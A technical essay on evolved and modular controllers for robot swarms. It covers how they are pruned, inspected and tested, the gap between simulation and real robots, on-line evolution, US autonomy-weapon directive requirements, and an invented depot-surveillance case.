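Evolved behaviour trees tend to contain many nodes that have no effect, so someone has to prune them before reading them. Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) did this in *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* for a single aircraft, the 20-gram, flapping-wing DelFly Explorer, which had to find a window in a room and fly through it. The best evolved tree had 32 nodes, and removing those without effect left eight. These were easy to summarise: the aircraft drifts slightly right by default, turns hard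 right near a wall, and turns moderately left when a window is in view. In 250 simulated flights, the evolved tree succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a larger tree designed by a person.

Neither tree worked at first on the real aircraft. The researchers adjusted only the final approach to the window, which did not help. They then compared each part of the tree with its behaviour in simulation and found, for example, that the real aircraft turned much more tightly and that its window detector never reached the required certainty. After they changed the corresponding numbers, the evolved tree succeeded in 14 of 26 flights and the human-designed one in 12. Tuning took three flights for the small evolved tree and eight for the larger human-designed one. The researchers had not foreseen the failures from reading the trees, but reading them helped with the repairs. They did not try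 to repair a neural network for comparison.

*Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics* (Jones, Studley and colleagues, 2018) describes the first evolved trees for swarms, which controlled 25 kilobots in a foraging task. Using the best tree, the swarm collected 7.5% of the theoretical maximum in simulation and 5.8% with real robots. The maximum assumes that every robot shuttles back and forth by the shortest route. The researchers simplified the best tree by hand. They replaced two variables that the program read but never set with zero, and deleted a test that compared a value with itself. The remaining tree had three parts: the robot drives forward until it reaches food, then turns and drives until it is out of the food area, and under some conditions makes extra left turns.

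Even expert readers may have misjudged one test in the third part of the tree. Jones and colleagues treat it as impossible to pass, because a kilobot would have to get 59 mm closer to the nest in half a second, and it covers only about 4 mm in that time. But the robot estimates this distance from its neighbours' messages. Outside the nest, a robot that receives no messages uses a default of 500 mm, and it averages the estimate over five updates. If a message then gives a distance of 100 mm, the average falls by 80 mm, so a robot could apparently pass the test without moving. Passing it would only cause another left turn. The mistake is easy to make because the test is in the tree and the averaging is in other code. Jones and colleagues also warn that understanding a tree does not make it possible to predict what the swarm will do.

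For larger trees, pruning by hand takes too long. Jones, Winfield and colleagues wrote software to do it in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), using rules such as "if one child of a sequence always fails, delete everything to its right". The software reduced one tree, which nine robots had evolved on their own computers, from 134 nodes to nine. They then simulated nine robots for 60 seconds with each version of the tree and compared complete logs of positions, sensor readings and motor commands, because any difference would have revealed an error in the pruning.

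The robots had to push a frisbee in one direction. Under the nine-node tree, a robot circles until the frisbee is in the centre of its view, then drives in a way that depends mostly on its compass heading. The researchers could work out from this why the frisbee would tend to move the right way. They needed simulation to find that a lone robot often ends up pushing it in circles, whereas two robots keep each other on course, partly through their collision avoidance, even though the tree has no rule for cooperation. Knowing the mechanism, they adjusted four numbers by hand so that a single robot could push better, which raised the whole swarm's simulated score from 0.27 to 0.30. The researchers knew from the reduced tree which numbers were worth changing, although an optimiser might have found the same four values.

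### Explaining a controller that nobody can read

Some controllers are neural networks, which are hard to read, and an opponent's controller may not be available at all. One approach is to watch the swarm and search for a readable program that produces the same movements. Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert tested this in *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (2022) on 100 simulated swarms of 20 robots. Each swarm ran a tree of three actions chosen from a list of nine, such as moving towards neighbours or moving north-east. An evolutionary algorithm, given only the robots' paths, looked for a tree that matched the swarm on eight measures, including its centre, its density and its largest radius. It recovered 75 of the 100 trees exactly. With six actions per tree, this fell to 43.

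The search was probably long enough, because the algorithm could try up to 1,500 candidates and only 729 different three-action trees exist. The failures more likely occurred because different programs can produce behaviour that looks the same. In 18 cases, the algorithm misidentified random motion as separation, in which robots avoid their neighbours. The difference could matter to someone planning to use the swarm at another density, because only separation depends on neighbours. An extracted tree is therefore only one possible explanation of a video, even if it matches the video perfectly.

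The test was also easier because the algorithm had the same nine actions used to build the hidden trees. An unknown swarm may use behaviours missing from the list, and the search will then return the nearest imitation. The measures are another weakness, because Jesus and Kuckling, using the same ones with cosine similarity, found aggregation and dispersion more alike than two kinds of flocking. Alharthi and colleagues used a straight-line distance and never failed to recover aggregation or dispersion, but Jesus and Kuckling found that formula unreliable too. They also mention *Ghost swarms*, a 2025 follow-up by Alharthi's team that infers the rules from changes a swarm leaves in its environment.

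*Turing Learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) presents a method for modelling robots' behaviour without choosing measures to compare it by. The method evolves models together with classifiers, which are evolved to distinguish the models' movements from real ones. In simulation, the models were more accurate than those from a method with fixed measures, and the method also worked on physical swarms. The classifiers can also detect abnormal behaviour, so they could be useful for monitoring a swarm after approval.

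If the network itself is available, an engineer can distil it into a tree by recording many sensor readings with the network's responses and fitting a small tree that responds in the same way. If the tree agrees with the network in 95% of updates, each robot would still act differently about 60 times in a two-minute run with ten updates a second. Any of these differences could lead the robot into situations missing from the recorded data, so the engineer should check that the tree behaves like the network by running a whole swarm on each and comparing them. Scheper and colleagues describe a similar check from research on locating the source of an odour, in which researchers tested their understanding of an evolved network by building an equivalent state machine.

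Other researchers look inside the network. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) studied simulated foragers that swarm more strongly when they have less of a resource in store. Some of the learned controller's internal values changed with the size of the store. When the researchers held those values at the level for a smaller store, the foragers gathered sooner. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the values changed the behaviour. However, it explains only one influence on the swarm and is far from a full account of what the controller might do.

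### Do readers predict better?

Researchers often take the benefit of readable controllers for granted. Montague, Hart and Paechter (2024), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, write that humans can easily interpret behaviour trees. *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms* describes its evolved strategies for directing a swarm as human-readable, and examines them alongside simulations to understand them. Neither these studies nor those of Maple, the DelFly or the kilobots compared how well people who had been shown a controller and people who had not could predict the robots' behaviour.

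The closest available evidence on predictability is discouraging. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021), which deals with single robots that interact with people, cites earlier work in which untrained users could not understand state machines. They had particular trouble tracing how the robot reached a decision, which matters most when something goes wrong. Engineers would presumably do better, but the students in Study A could read every line of their own C++ code and still did not foresee that it would perform worse on real robots. The claim that readable swarm controllers are easier to predict is therefore mostly an assumption. There is better evidence that they are easier to repair, but it comes from a few case studies in which the researchers read their own controllers.

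Testing the assumption would take few resources. Three groups of engineers could watch the same videos of a swarm of 20. One group would also read the correct controller, another a subtly wrong one, and the third no controller. All would then predict the score, the final positions and the worst failure for swarms of 10 and 40, and state how confident they were. If the group with the wrong controller was as confident as the group with the correct one, reviewers would be getting a false sense of security from readable controllers.

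### An inspection checklist

1. Obtain the program that will actually run on the robots, including the code that processes sensor readings. Find out whether it acts or checks its conditions first, how often it updates, and what a robot does when no action is running.
2. Prune parts that have no effect, then run the original and the pruned version from identical starts with identical random numbers. The logs should match exactly. Approve the original, not the simplified copy.
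3. For every behaviour, write down what ends it and whether that can happen in the intended area and with the intended number of robots.
4. Convert each probability into an average time, and each time into a distance travelled. Then change every probability slightly, especially those set to exactly 0 or 1, and simulate again.
5. For each rule that prevents harm, name the sensor reading it needs. Work out what the robot does if that reading is missing, late or wrong.
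6. Predict on paper what one robot will do alone, what two will do when they meet, and what happens when one stops in another's path. Simulate all three. Anyone who gets the single robot wrong has not understood the controller yet.
7. Predict the behaviour of the full swarm, half of it and twice as many robots before running any of them, and keep the wrong predictions on file with the right ones.
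8. If the explanation comes from a video or a distilled tree, test it on runs that played no part in producing it, and look for a second explanation that fits equally well.
9. Have someone who did not design the controller repeat steps 3 to 6, and settle every disagreement by a test.

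## Controllers that keep changing after deployment

Inspecting a controller is useful only if the robots then go on running it. In on-line design they do not, because they keep searching for better controllers while they carry out the mission. (A language model that rewrites the robots' code during a mission has the same effect.)

The main form of on-line design for swarms is embodied evolution, in which each robot runs a candidate controller and exchanges candidates with the robots it meets. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) defines it by three features: no central authority selects the controllers, the search continues after deployment, and the robots try out their candidates at the same time in a shared environment. The robots may therefore be running many different controllers at once, whereas Chocolate and EvoStick give every robot the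 same one.

### Passing on one weight at a time

*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes the first working example, which used eight robots, each 12 cm across, in a 1.3 by 2 metre pen. The robots had to drive to a lamp in the middle. Each ran a tiny neural network whose only sensor input was which of the robot's two light sensors received more light. The network had four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were $16^4=65{,}536$ possible controllers.

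Each robot also kept an "energy" value between 10 and 255, which recorded its recent success and had nothing to do with its battery. It repeated these steps:

1. Drive as the network dictates. On reaching the lamp, add 127 to the energy value, then move to a random place at the edge of the pen and start again.
2. Draw a random number up to 255. If the energy value is higher, pick one of the four weights at random, change it by −1, 0 or 1, broadcast the result, and subtract 1 from the energy value.
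3. If a weight arrives from another robot, draw a new random number. If the energy value is lower than this number, overwrite the robot's own corresponding weight with the one received.

A robot with an energy value of 200 broadcasts in about 78% of its draws and accepts about 22% of the weights it receives. At a value of 50, it broadcasts in about 20% and accepts about 80%. Selection therefore happens whenever two robots come within about 4 cm of each other, and weights tend to pass from successful robots to unsuccessful ones without either robot needing the other's score.

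The runs lasted 140 minutes. Within the first 20, the eight robots together were reaching the lamp four times a minute, although all their weights had started at zero. They eventually did better than robots using the best controller the researchers could tune by hand, but with six runs of each, the difference fell just short of the usual 95% confidence level. The evolved robots mostly drove in loops. The hand-tuned robots took a more direct path but had to drive more slowly, because they read their light sensors so rarely that they overshot at higher speeds. Watson and colleagues suggest this speed limit as one of several possible reasons the looping robots did better. A simulator could easily leave out the infrequent sensor readings that caused it.

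### Evolution without a mission score

The lamp gave each robot a simple way to measure its success, but Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues used no such measure in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*. In their algorithm, mEDEA, each robot runs one set of network weights for 400 time steps, continually broadcasting it to nearby robots and storing the sets it receives. It then deletes its own set, picks a stored one at random, changes it slightly and runs that. A robot that has received nothing stops and waits for another robot to come past.

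Selection occurs even though no robot compares controllers. A controller leaves many copies if its robot meets many others, and few or none if its robot gets stuck in a corner. This selection disappears if every robot receives every other robot's set of weights, because all sets then have the same chance. The researchers' real arena was small enough for this to happen, so they limited each robot to 17 stored sets.

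The controllers that survive are those that spread well, and they may not do what the user wants. In one simulated test, the robots could detect a "sun" that was useful only as a meeting place. The researchers examined one run from each of 213 combinations of swarm size and radio range. The robots agreed on moving towards the sun in 59% of these runs and away from it in 8%, and the population died out in 20%. To get a mission done, a designer has to make the spread of controllers depend on performing it. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes a common way to do this, in which useful actions refill an energy store and a controller is replaced when the store is empty.

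The team also ran eight experiments of 30 to 45 minutes with about 20 real e-pucks. In the one they describe in detail, 14 to 18 of the 19 robots were active in the first 400 seconds, and many were gathering at the sun. The swarm then suddenly lost this behaviour, and the number of active robots fell to eight. Later, all 19 were active again and most were at the sun. A test would have shown gathering in the sixth minute but not a few minutes later. The other seven experiments also included periods without any shared behaviour.

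### Copying the neighbour with the better score

In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021), Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues ran a learning algorithm on 64 kilobots in flexible 3D-printed shells, which let them collide without jamming. A lit circle covered 6% of a round arena 1.5 m across. Each robot started with random weights that determined how it reacted to light, and kept an average of its own light readings. It copied the weights of any robot within about 7 cm that reported a higher average. Over four runs, the share of robots in the light rose to about 40%, or 26 robots, compared with about four if the robots had been spread evenly.

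The robots could judge their own performance in this mission because, if they mix well, the share of time one robot spends in the light is close to the share of the swarm that is in the light. In many other missions, a robot can't estimate the swarm's performance from its own experience. A robot that helps to form a communication network, for example, cannot detect with its own sensors whether the network has split somewhere else. Even in the light task, a robot with a poor controller sometimes got a high average by luck and passed its weights on, which Ben Zion and colleagues compare to spreading "fake news".

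Suitable hardware is becoming cheaper. *Pogobot* (Loi, Macabre and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that costs about €250 and is intended partly for this kind of learning. More than 200 are in daily use in Paris, but the article reports no learning experiments.

### Evolving behaviour trees on board

Jones and colleagues used another form of self-assessment to evolve their frisbee-pushing trees in 2019. Their nine e-pucks carried graphics processors. Each robot kept 256 trees and tested them in its own simulator, which modelled the whole swarm for 60 seconds. After each generation, which took about 12 seconds, the robot broadcast its best tree and replaced its eight worst with good ones from other robots. Every two minutes, it loaded its best tree as its controller.

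The score was the frisbee's speed in the right direction, as a share of a robot's top speed. Over 20 runs of 16 minutes, the trees ended with an average of 0.21 in simulation. The real swarm's average rose from almost zero to 0.085 in the last two minutes, or about 1.1 cm per second. In four of the 20 runs, the frisbee's net movement during those two minutes was in the wrong direction.

The researchers compared the real and simulated scores run by run and attributed the difference to sampling error in 18 of the 20 runs. But the real score was lower in 19 of the 20, which is a clear loss overall. Evolving on the robots did not remove the reality gap, because the trials still took place in a simulator. The way controllers were tested may also have contributed. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* points out that this kind of test can overestimate cooperation, because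 the other robots may be running different controllers.

The trees are readable in principle, and software can prune them. But nine robots each loading seven trees in 16 minutes produce up to 63 trees to read, and each tree is out of date after two minutes.

### What the swarm gains and what it risks

When candidate controllers run on the real robots, as in the experiments with the lamp, the sun and the lit circle, the search cannot exploit a simulator's flaws, and the controllers do not have to transfer from simulation to reality. The search can also respond to conditions that nobody foresaw. The best evidence for this from mEDEA comes from simulation. After 75 generations, the researchers suddenly required 100 simulated robots to collect food to stay active. Many stopped at first, but the number of active robots soon recovered, and the population died out in only three of 100 runs. However,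 the simulator gave stopped robots new energy, which robots in the field might not get.

In the detailed e-puck experiment, moving the sun reduced the number of active robots to 14, before it recovered to 18. This recovery is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because the relevant network weights hardly changed, and a controller that drives towards the sun works wherever the sun is. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto also cite robots that recovered from hardware damage by searching for new controllers, but these were single robots.

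The main practical obstacle is time. Watson and colleagues quote an example in which evolution on one real robot would take about five years, and calculate that 100 robots in parallel would need 18 days. In half an hour, 20 e-pucks running mEDEA can try about 500 controllers, while EvoStick uses 200,000 simulations for one design. The limited time helps explain why the controllers that learned from real trials were so small and their tasks so simple. Long runs also drain batteries and wear out parts. Watson's robots could run for 140 minutes only because they drew power from an electrified floor.

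The search also has to try bad controllers to find good ones. A bad controller usually makes a small wheeled robot stand still or bump into a wall, but it can make a drone crash. Letting the robots learn longer before a mission does not fully solve this, because the search keeps producing new variants for as long as it runs.

### Assurance for a controller that changes

A controller that keeps changing after deployment may no longer be the one that passed the tests, so a reviewer has to approve how it can change. Several safeguards can support that approval, but each has a drawback.

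The designer can limit what may change. Watson's controller has four weights, so engineers could simulate all 65,536 versions of it in advance. But this would cover only swarms in which every robot runs the same version. Eight robots that may each run a different version can form about $8\times10^{33}$ combinations, so complete testing is impossible even for a very small controller. Tight limits can also exclude the best solutions. Capping the motors at the highest speed that worked for the hand-tuned controller would have ruled out the fast looping behaviour.

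A fixed safety layer can override whatever the search produces. Jones and colleagues placed collision avoidance above every evolved tree, where evolution could not alter it. Its protection depends on the sensors. Their robots' proximity sensors operated 35 mm above the ground and could not detect the 20 mm high frisbee, so the layer would not have protected any other low object either. In the mEDEA experiments, the e-pucks detected obstacles only within 1 cm. The search can also produce behaviour that relies on the layer, as it did in the frisbee task and with some of the swarms in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*. Changing the layer later may therefore change the collective behaviour, so engineers would have to repeat the tests.

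Robots that run simulations on board can reject a candidate controller before using it. Jones's robots used simulation to choose the tree with the best score, but they could also have used it to reject trees that broke a rule. Each robot completed about 21 simulations per second, so it could have tested its chosen tree 300 times in about 14 seconds. If none of those runs broke the rule, the violation rate in that simulator would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This much simulation requires a powerful processor, which limits battery life to about an hour and a half. The simulator also has to match the robot's current situation. It is likely to be wrong if the robot has damaged a wheel or entered unfamiliar ground, which is when the robot most needs a new controller.

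Each robot can also store the approved controller and return to it when something goes wrong. This takes little memory, but choosing the trigger is difficult. If the trigger is a drop in the robot's own score, bad luck will set it off, and a robot that overestimates its score will never revert. A strict trigger would have ended the e-puck experiment when the swarm stopped gathering, although the swarm later recovered. An operator could order the return, but the order might not reach every robot if it is passed between neighbours. A timer avoids this problem but also discards useful learning. The old controller may not suit a damaged robot or the new surroundings, and it would start from positions that no test had covered. A mEDEA e-puck that was inactive for five generations instead restarted with random weights.

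Logging helps to explain an accident only after it has happened, by showing investigators which controller each robot was running at the time. Watson's team could not record which weights their robots exchanged. Jones and colleagues recorded the ancestry and simulated score of every tree, and the full code of each robot's best tree in every generation. They used Wi-Fi and a central computer to do this, which a swarm in the field may not have. Robots can store their logs on board instead, but the log is then lost if the drone is lost.

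Robots in a military swarm that copy controllers by radio could also copy one from an opponent. Under the rule that Ben Zion's robots followed, a robot would adopt an opponent's weights if they came with a false report of a very high score. Authenticating messages would block outsiders but not a captured drone that still held valid keys. Each drone would also have to check the controllers it received, which takes time and computing power.

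The simplest safeguard is to let the robots learn only during trials. Watson and colleagues suggest evolving controllers in simulation first and then fine-tuning them on the real robots, and Birattari and colleagues also expect hybrids of off-line and on-line design to have a role. If engineers then stop the learning, give every robot the same controller and test that version, they can forecast its behaviour and inspect it as they would any other controller. The swarm would still have learned from real sensors and collisions, but it could no longer adapt to damage or new surroundings during the mission.

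## Choosing between performance and assurance

A neural network can express far more strategies than a state machine built from twelve modules, and networks do sometimes score higher in simulation. On real e-pucks, however, modular controllers have usually scored higher. A person could also read them, so those answerable for a swarm usually did not have to give up performance to get assurance.

### How much better a network must look in simulation

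Let $S_N$ and $S_M$ be the simulated scores of a network and a modular controller, and let $r_N$ and $r_M$ be the shares of those scores that they keep on real robots. The network does better in reality only if

$$\frac{S_N}{S_M}>\frac{r_M}{r_N}.$$

When Ligot and Birattari tested new designs from both methods on e-puck robots, EvoStick's networks kept an average of 19% of their simulated score and Chocolate's state machines kept 71%. A network would therefore have to score about 3.7 times as high in simulation (0.71/0.19) to match a state machine on the robots. For example, a Chocolate controller that collects 30 items in simulation should collect about 21 on the robots, and a network would have to collect about 112 in simulation to match it.

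The true ratio could be quite different from 3.7. It is 2.4 if both averages lie at the ends of their 95% confidence intervals that favour the network, and 6.7 if they lie at the opposite ends. Even 2.4 would have been hard to reach in the 2021 comparison, where the networks scored only about as well as Chocolate in simulation, or somewhat better. A ratio of 3.7 is impossible in some missions. If 20 robots have to gather on a patch and Chocolate gets six of them there in simulation, a network would have to get 22 there.

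Two missions, foraging and gathering on one of two patches, are too few to settle the question in general. The confidence intervals describe how much controllers differed within those missions and show almost nothing about how much the ratio would change in a third. EvoStick is also a simple method, and a network that keeps more of its simulated score needs a much smaller lead. The ratio falls to 1.8 if the network keeps 40% of its score, and to 1.2 if it keeps 60%. The evolved boats that monitored an area near Lisbon did better on the water than in simulation, so a network like theirs could win even with a lower simulated score than its rival.

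Ligot and Birattari's collection of earlier results, which includes controllers from ten neuroevolutionary and six modular methods, shows the same trend as the two missions. If the typical forecast was too high, the collection's median errors imply a ratio between four and five. All of those controllers ran on e-pucks, so the data cannot show what the ratio would be for drones.

### When the tradeoff should return

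A modular controller has no advantage if its modules cannot produce the behavior the mission requires, because 71% of a score near zero is still near zero. Writing another module keeps the controller readable, so the user often gives up engineering time instead of assurance.

The choice is harder for robots with rich sensors. A person can easily write a rule for each of the three floor colours that Chocolate's conditions distinguish, but not for every pattern of pixels in a camera image, so some part of the system will probably have to learn. Kegeleirs and Birattari want swarm research to move to robots with computer vision and better communication, but they think it's unclear whether artificial evolution could produce effective behaviours for such robots. The e-puck results therefore don't show which kind of controller would perform better on them.

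An opponent who adapts could also change the ranking. A simple swarm may be easy to exploit. If an opponent notices that the drones always fly towards a light, for example, a few lamps will draw them away. A network with less regular behaviour might be harder to work out by watching. But an opponent who captures a drone can copy its network, run it in a simulator and search for inputs that mislead it, without understanding how the network works. Kegeleirs and Birattari list capture and infiltration by hostile robots among the attacks on swarms, and describe robust, field-tested security as an open problem. It would be unwise to rely on a network's obscurity for protection. It is more useful to be able to replace a compromised controller quickly with one that has already passed its tests.

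### What official rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. It excludes unarmed platforms.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether that deadline left enough time for analysis and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. The requirements below come from the 2023 text, so a developer needs to check whether a newer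 version has replaced it.

Someone responsible for a swarm needs limits on its worst-case behaviour. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for further input. The designer of a swarm has to decide whether such a limit applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. If each drone may pursue a target for ten minutes and then hand it to a neighbour, every drone can obey the rule while the swarm pursues the target for hours. The directive sets no numerical limit on failures. It defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns a senior research official to oversee the development of minimum thresholds.

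The approver also has to know the conditions in which the evidence holds. The directive calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for tests within those uses. For a swarm, that should mean stating which numbers of drones, spacings, wind conditions and losses of radio contact the tests covered. The White House memorandum distinguishes reliability, which is performance without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which includes performance outside the intended conditions. A controller can easily have one without the other. Kegeleirs and Birattari mention that even a random walk tuned for kilobots performs poorly on e-pucks.

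After an accident, investigators need to find the cause. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. With a state machine, a log can record which behaviour each drone was running and which condition made it switch. With a network, engineers can replay the sensor readings and reproduce every output, but they still have to work out why those readings led to a bad decision. With either controller, twelve drones updating ten times a second produce 144,000 log entries in 20 minutes. Investigators can reconstruct an interaction between drones only if the drones' clocks agree.

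The rules on retesting affect the choice of controller most directly. The U.S. Department of Defense requires that any change made after initial operational testing be tested to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must identify new operating states and examine how the system behaves in each. If the table of possible transitions between states changes, the whole system may need another operational test. An operating state here is any variable that reflects the system's status, so the term is broader than the states of a Chocolate controller. Still, a reviewer can compare two state machines and list the transitions that differ. Retraining a network, however, may change every weight, and the reviewer cannot tell from the new weights which situations the change affects, so the cautious response is to repeat every test.

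This creates a problem for automatic design if every mission gets a new controller. The gardener in the example from Birattari and colleagues skips tests on the customer's lawn, but a weapons developer would not be allowed to skip testing. The directive also requires AI-enabled weapons to be quick to reprogram. Rerunning an optimiser may take only hours, but repeating the flight tests could take weeks.

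One option would be to ask for approval of a narrow family of controllers, such as one state diagram with four numbers that may vary within tested ranges. The directive does not describe such an arrangement. It requires another senior review when changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take a weapon outside what the officials approved, so whether a new controller needed review would depend largely on how they had worded the approval.

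Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to swarms. The directive does not prescribe a method. Proof would be the strongest method, but Kegeleirs and Birattari report that early verification methods could not handle the number of states in a large swarm. Later methods handle more robots, but they often lack a model that engineers can also simulate and test, and some newer ones check only the software. For most swarms, the analysis must therefore rely on deliberate searches for bad behaviour and on tests with real robots.

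Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for saying that testing should provide "sufficient confidence", where the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure". It also objects that officials can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Suppliers under time pressure might overlook that the waiver clause covers that review but not the separate testing section. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the Secretary of Defense must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and expected duration.

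Other governments and alliances have their own standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight", from a November 2024 publication, and a September 2025 call by 42 states for "meaningful human control". These phrases concern the role of people in decisions to use force and do not specify how many flights a swarm controller must pass.

### What military programmes disclose

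Recent public accounts of US programmes give some detail on funding and organisation. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator, an earlier drone programme. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other autonomous systems is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

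Neither account discloses whether people, optimisers or language models produce the controllers, how much performance they lose between simulation and flight, or how many flights they must pass. Both describe policy and organisation, so the omission is not evidence of poor testing, but outsiders cannot use them to judge any particular swarm. Information about reviews has also been scarce. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review under the directive. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review.

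It is also often unclear whether a military "swarm" is a swarm in the strict sense. CSIS describes orchestration software that combines sensor data, assigns tasks and keeps track of hundreds or thousands of drones. Each manufacturer ships its own version, such as Anduril's Lattice. The behaviour of a system that controls every drone from one place may be easier to log than that of a system in which drones react only to their neighbours, but a fault or a cut link can affect every drone at once. The e-puck results do not predict how well orchestration software will work.

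CSIS concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike entirely on its own, although it also calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. It argues that indefinite caution has a downside, because Russia learns from every engagement, and it recommends starting experiments now in US training exercises. This is a good argument for testing early but a much weaker one for approving a controller before the tests are complete, and CSIS itself asks for systematic evaluation of where autonomous systems fail.

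### Mixed designs

A designer can choose an option between a single network and a controller without any learned parts. Nata and Arlequin, for example, put evolved networks inside a state machine. After an accident, investigators can use a log to trace the failure to one of the networks, but not to a cause within it. The designer still has to test the combination with a full swarm.

For drones with cameras, it may be better to confine learning to recognition. A network detects whether a vehicle is in view, and a readable rule determines what the drone does. Engineers can measure the network's errors on thousands of labelled images without flying a drone. They must then simulate the swarm with those errors, including errors shared by several drones. If three drones each miss a vehicle 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases, but fog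 could obscure the view of all three at once.

Another option is to add a separate safety layer to a learned controller. The layer stops a drone before it crosses a boundary or gets too close to another drone, whatever the network commands. This is the best way to justify a limit on worst-case behaviour, because engineers can analyse a short rule about distance and speed without understanding the network. The layer does not ensure that the swarm performs its mission well, and drones may crowd along the boundary and block one another. A drone that misjudges its position can also cross the boundary without the layer detecting it.

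Human review after automatic design takes less work than either. A reviewer can reject a state machine with a dead end, or notice that a behaviour depends on a sensor that fails in the rain. The full swarm still needs testing, and if the reviewer edits the controller, its earlier test results no longer apply.

The review can come before the search instead. Birattari and colleagues accept that a fully automatic method may start from a catalogue of templates prepared by an expert, as long as nobody intervenes for the specific mission. If reviewers have examined each template and the optimiser may change only a few numbers, they know in advance what kind of controller it will produce. However, the optimiser can't find any strategy that doesn't fit a template.

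### A decision procedure, with an invented case

Suppose a defence ministry wants to watch the ground around 30 supply depots at night. Each site covers up to one square kilometre and has a public road along one side. Twelve unarmed quadcopters must keep the recently observed area of the site as large as possible without ever crossing the road. All results in this case are invented.

1. Ask whether the mission needs a swarm. At 8 m/s, with a camera view 40 m wide, 12 drones could cover a square kilometre in about four and a half minutes by flying preset lanes. Their behaviour would be much easier to predict. The ministry prefers a swarm because jamming may cut the radio link, and the remaining drones must then fill gaps by themselves when others fail. If a few scripted backup plans could handle this, it should use those.

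2. Separate the limits from the score. The drones must not cross the road and must stay at least 5 m apart. The score is the average share of the site seen in the previous ten minutes, and any flight below 70% counts as a failure. No amount of coverage can compensate for a drone over the road.

3. Find out which rules apply. The US directive would not cover an unarmed surveillance swarm, though drone swarms usually need waivers from aviation rules. If the drones will pass targets to a weapon, the ministry should get legal advice now, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to an operator. Following its testing section voluntarily would also make a later change of use less painful.

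4. Match the design method to the number of missions. For one depot, Birattari and colleagues' advice would favour manual or semi-automatic design. With 30 depots an automatic method may pay off, but 30 different controllers would need 30 sets of tests. The ministry therefore asks for one controller, designed on many simulated sites, that receives the boundary as data. A new depot then changes the map and not the program. Engineers produce a modular candidate with a learned vehicle detector, and a neural network trained for the whole task.

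5. Build the boundary layer before comparing the candidates. A drone flying at 8 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 8 m to stop. A half-second delay adds 4 m and a position error of 5 m brings the total to 17 m, so the layer has to act at least that far from the road. In 300 test approaches, no drone crosses, which puts the crossing rate below 1% per approach with 95% confidence. That is not good enough. If a flight includes 50 approaches, a rate of 1% would still mean about a 40% chance of at least one crossing. The engineers must also show that the braking and delay figures hold in the strongest permitted wind, and make a drone land when its position readings disagree, since jamming could cause errors far larger than 5 m.

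6. Work out the break-even before flying. In simulation, the modular controller averages 84% coverage and the network 93%. The network's lead is a factor of 1.11, so it wins on average if the share of its score that it keeps is at least 90% as large as the modular controller's share. The e-puck ratio of 3.7 is a warning here, but it comes from different robots and missions, and the ministry needs its own measurement.

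7. Fly both, and apply the limits and the minimum before looking at averages. Over 30 flights each, neither candidate breaks a limit. The network averages 80% and the modular controller 78%, but six of the network's flights fall below 70% and none of the modular controller's do. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. The ministry chooses the modular controller and gives up two points of average coverage. Had only the network met the minimum, the engineers should first have looked for a missing module, and then considered the network inside the same limits.

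8. Have people who have read the controller try to defeat it. They find that a few parked vehicles attract five drones and leave a gap on the other side of the site. The engineers add a rule that at most two drones may investigate the same place. Without a radio link the drones have to count their neighbours by camera, so the team also tests what happens when they miscount.

9. Test the final version again from the beginning. The earlier 30 flights helped to select the controller, and the new rule has changed its transitions. It takes 59 new flights without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of flights would fall below 70% under the same conditions. At 40 minutes each, including battery changes, that is about 39 hours of testing.

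10. Write the approval for one version under stated conditions. It covers 10 to 12 drones, the tested range of site shapes, and winds no stronger than those in the tests. If only nine drones are left, they return to base. A new depot within that range needs a few check flights, while a new transition or a retrained vehicle detector means repeating the 59. A different airframe sends the ministry back to step 5, with a newly designed controller. Adding a weapon ends the approval.
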